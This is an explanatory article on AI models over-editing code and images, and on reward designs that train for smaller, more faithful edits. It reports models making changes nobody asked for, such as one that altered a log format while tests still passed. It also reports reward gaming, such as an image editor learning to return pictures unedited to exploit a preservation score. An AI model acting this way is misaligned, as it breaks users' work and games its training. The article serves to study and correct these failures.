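To check that the measure matches what developers care about, the researchers showed three experienced programmers 100 pairs of working repairs, without saying which model had written them. Excluding ties, most of the programmers found the repair with lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. One reviewer separately checked 100 repairs with high excess and found unnecessary edits in 79 and valid alternative fixes in 17, while four were unclear. A high score is therefore good evidence of over-editing, but some bugs have more than one reasonable fix.

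Some of the extra edits could cause problems. Among 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks and 63% rewrote how the function processed its data. About 35% changed what the function returned or did to other data, though AI annotators agreed only moderately on this category. In one repair, GPT-5.5 changed a log of processor measurements from one record per line to a single JSON array. The tests still passed, but another program that reads the log line by line could fail.

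Errors can also build up when a model edits the same document repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, including programming and music notation. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The models made a few severe errors rather than many small ones.

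### Training a model to make smaller repairs

A preservation prompt only works when the user remembers to include it. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried to make small repairs the default by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 4,141 buggy programs in four ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning on known repairs taught the model to reverse the inserted bugs.
- Supervised fine-tuning on its own repairs used up to three of the smallest working repairs among eight attempts at each program.
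- DPO taught it to prefer its smallest working repair to its largest.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded working repairs and deducted their excess edit distance.

They tested the results on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 new kinds. They also measured how much the model's score changed on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which the original model scored 32.6%.

| Training | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | Change in LiveCodeBench score |
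|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, known repairs | 93% | 46% | −0.01 | −14.9 points |
| Supervised, own repairs | 78% | 78% | 0.11 | −6.9 points |
| DPO | 75% | 79% | 0.09 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80% | 78% | 0.05 | +0.6 points |

The model that imitated known repairs learned to undo particular bugs, but this didn't carry over to new ones. Its excess editing on new bugs was tiny, but that measurement includes only the 46% of repairs that passed. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own repairs did generalize, so the source of the examples seems to matter as well as the training method. This fits the earlier finding that models forget less when they train on their own recent outputs.

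The last three methods passed almost the same share of tests on new bugs, so their edits can be compared at roughly equal correctness. Reinforcement learning made the smallest edits and was the only one that didn't lower the general programming score. But the small edits may not be the reason the score held up, because reinforcement learning often preserves earlier abilities anyway.

The reward also had to account for edit size. When Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness alone, excess editing on new bugs was 0.19, compared with 0.05 when the reward included edit size. A reward that only checks whether code works doesn't penalize unnecessary changes to the rest of the function.

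The tendency to make small edits carried over to real bugs in Java, which was not part of this training. In a 14-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning reduced the excess from 0.105 to 0.074, while the share of bugs fixed hardly changed (14.9% before and 14.5% after). This result rests on relatively few repairs because the success rate was low.

### Rewarding the edit and the rest of the picture separately

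There is direct evidence that reward optimization can make image editors over-edit. *UniWorld-V2* (2025) introduced Edit-R1, a tuning method that shows a vision-language model the original picture, the edited picture and the instruction, and uses the model's score as the reward. The score covers the whole picture, and small changes in the background may not affect it.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoEdit*, compared two published editors before and after tuning with Edit-R1. They marked the part of each picture that the instruction concerned and measured how much everything else had changed. One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

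$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{average squared pixel difference}}.$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and each drop of 3 decibels roughly doubles the squared difference. In the next table, PSNR and the perceptual distance LPIPS cover only the area outside the edit, and a vision-language model scored the edits out of 10. People also ranked the versions of each editor on 100 examples, with 1 as the best rank. They ranked three versions of FLUX.1 Kontext and four of Qwen-Image-Edit, including one not shown here.

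| Editor | Edit score | PSNR | LPIPS | Average human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 6.29 | 24.2 | 0.150 | 2.1 |
| With Edit-R1 | 7.11 | 19.0 | 0.214 | 2.6 |
| With CoCoEdit | 6.94 | 25.3 | 0.139 | 1.6 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 7.56 | 19.5 | 0.185 | 2.7 |
| With Edit-R1 | 7.75 | 18.4 | 0.214 | 3.3 |
| With CoCoEdit | 7.75 | 22.3 | 0.162 | 1.4 |

Tuning with Edit-R1 raised both models' edit scores but made them change more of the picture outside the edit. For FLUX.1 Kontext, the fall in PSNR means the squared pixel difference more than tripled. People ranked both tuned models below the untuned ones, despite the tuned models' higher edit scores.

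CoCoEdit, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, gives each picture two scores. A vision-language model judges the edit, and a second score measures how closely the pixels outside the edited region match the original. The total is

$$r = 0.8\,r_{\text{edit}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{preservation}}.$$

CoCoEdit also directly penalizes changes outside the region marked for editing, so that the model learns where the unwanted change occurred. It needs the marked regions only during training, and users can edit with an ordinary written instruction.

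Comparing the two tuned versions of Qwen-Image-Edit is almost a direct test of the minimal-change hypothesis. Their edit scores were the same to two decimal places, but the CoCoEdit version changed less of the surrounding picture, and people clearly preferred it. The edit scores deserve some caution because they come from a larger version of CoCoEdit's reward model. LPIPS is a better independent check because CoCoEdit didn't train on it.

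*Edit-GRPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two rewards separate throughout training. A language model finds the object named in the instruction, and a segmentation network marks it in both the original and the edited picture. The edited region is everything marked in either picture. The edit reward updates only the editing model's choices inside that region, and the preservation reward updates only its choices outside it.

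Suppose a user asks a model to make a blue car red, and the model produces two pictures. The first has a red car but blurs the street behind it, while the second keeps the street sharp but leaves the car blue. If training adds the reward for making the edit to the reward for preserving everything else, the pictures may tie and the model learns nothing from comparing them. With separate rewards, training can reinforce the red car from the first picture and the sharp street from the second.

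Xu and colleagues tested this by tuning FLUX.1 Kontext with different combinations of rewards. They counted a pixel outside the edited region as unchanged if its three colour values, each from 0 to 255, differed from the original by less than 20 in total.

| Training | Pixels unchanged outside the edit | Edit score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 6.04 |
| Edit reward only | 52.5% | 6.44 |
| Preservation reward only | 64.1% | 5.09 |
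| Both, added together | 57.9% | 6.15 |
| Both, kept separate | 60.3% | 6.34 |

Keeping the rewards separate gave better results on both measures than adding them. Preservation improved modestly, but two in five pixels outside the edit still changed by at least the threshold, though such changes may be barely visible. Edit-R1 scored higher on the edit (6.84) but left only 52.0% of pixels outside the edit unchanged. On Qwen-Image-Edit, Edit-GRPO did better than Edit-R1 on both measures, with 63.0% of these pixels unchanged compared with 51.0%, and an edit score of 7.83 compared with 7.77.

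Both methods depend on marking the right region. If a model told to recolour a dog draws a much larger dog, Edit-GRPO treats the extra area as part of the edit, so the change there doesn't lower the preservation reward. Still, a region taken from the request shows more directly what should stay the same than GARDO's method, which uses disagreement between reward models to decide which pictures to penalize.

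### What a model gains by doing nothing

A model that returns the user's material unchanged gets a perfect preservation score, and it can score better on excess edit distance than a model that makes the correct edit. For example, returning the 40-token function with its bug intact gives an excess of −0.025, while the correct one-token repair gives 0.

Zhu and colleagues avoid this in their evaluation by measuring excess only for repairs that pass the tests. In reinforcement learning, they use the reward

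$$r=\begin{cases}0.1-E & \text{if the repair passes the tests}\\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

The correct one-token repair scores 0.1 and the untouched bug scores −0.2, so doing nothing is no longer rewarded more than fixing the bug. But the version that fixed the bug and added an input check has an excess of 0.325, so it scores −0.225, less than the broken function. Any working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores below a failure, although most users would rather have working code with an unnecessary check. The trained model still passed 78% of the tests on new bugs, so this penalty probably didn't do much harm here. A developer could avoid the problem by never letting a working repair score below a failed one.

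An image editor trained by Wu and colleagues also eventually learned to return pictures unedited when the edit and preservation scores had equal weight. PSNR rose quickly while the edit score collapsed. The researchers attribute this to the preservation score being more sensitive than the edit score. A vision-language model may give several edits the same score even when their pixel-based preservation scores differ slightly. Training then favours the edit that changed the picture least, and the edits keep shrinking as this repeats.

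CoCoEdit's 80–20 weighting prevents the collapse by making the edit score count for more. For pictures with low overall scores, CoCoEdit also penalizes changing too little inside the marked region. The amount of change required depends on the task, because removing a person takes a larger change than adjusting the person's pose.

In Edit-GRPO, the preservation reward doesn't apply inside the edited region, so the model can't earn it by leaving the requested object unchanged. Training on the preservation reward alone still lowered the edit score, because both regions share the same network weights. The edit reward pushes the model to make the change. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that separating the rewards reduces but doesn't eliminate the conflict between them.

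*UniWorld-V2* notes that even without reward optimization, editors trained only by supervised fine-tuning can ignore complex instructions and reproduce the original picture. Wu and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on their own data, with an added penalty for changes outside the edit. This raised Qwen-Image-Edit's PSNR from 19.5 to 20.3 but lowered its edit score from 7.56 to 7.22.

### When the smallest change is the wrong aim

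Developers can train directly for minimal change if they can separately check whether the model did what the user asked and whether everything else stayed the same. Both checks are possible for code with inserted bugs, because tests check the repair and the original function shows what to keep. They are also possible for local picture edits if the area to be changed is marked accurately. Proofreading could probably work the same way, since developers could insert spelling and grammar mistakes into correct text and reward a model for removing only those.

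Refactoring, which means reorganizing a program without changing what it does, needs a different measure. A good refactoring may rename every variable and split one long function into five, so its token edit distance should be large. Only the program's behaviour has to stay the same, and a model that minimized edits would leave the untidy code in place. Zhu and colleagues therefore exclude such tasks from their study.

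Restyling has the same problem. If a user asks for a holiday photo as a watercolour, almost every pixel should change, but the people, their poses and the layout should usually stay the same. Both image studies leave style and tone edits out of their preservation measurements because these edits have no clear boundary between what should change and what shouldn't. Training on preservation didn't generally ruin these edits, but it could limit how much they improved. On one test, FLUX.1 Kontext's style score rose from 5.69 to 6.55 with Edit-R1, but only to 5.76 with CoCoEdit. With Qwen-Image-Edit, the two methods did about equally well.

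A request to make an essay more persuasive is harder still, because the author may welcome new arguments but not a new conclusion. Counting changed words can't distinguish new arguments from a new conclusion. An entailment classifier could compare the essay's main claims before and after the edit, but the author may have to say which claims are open to revision.
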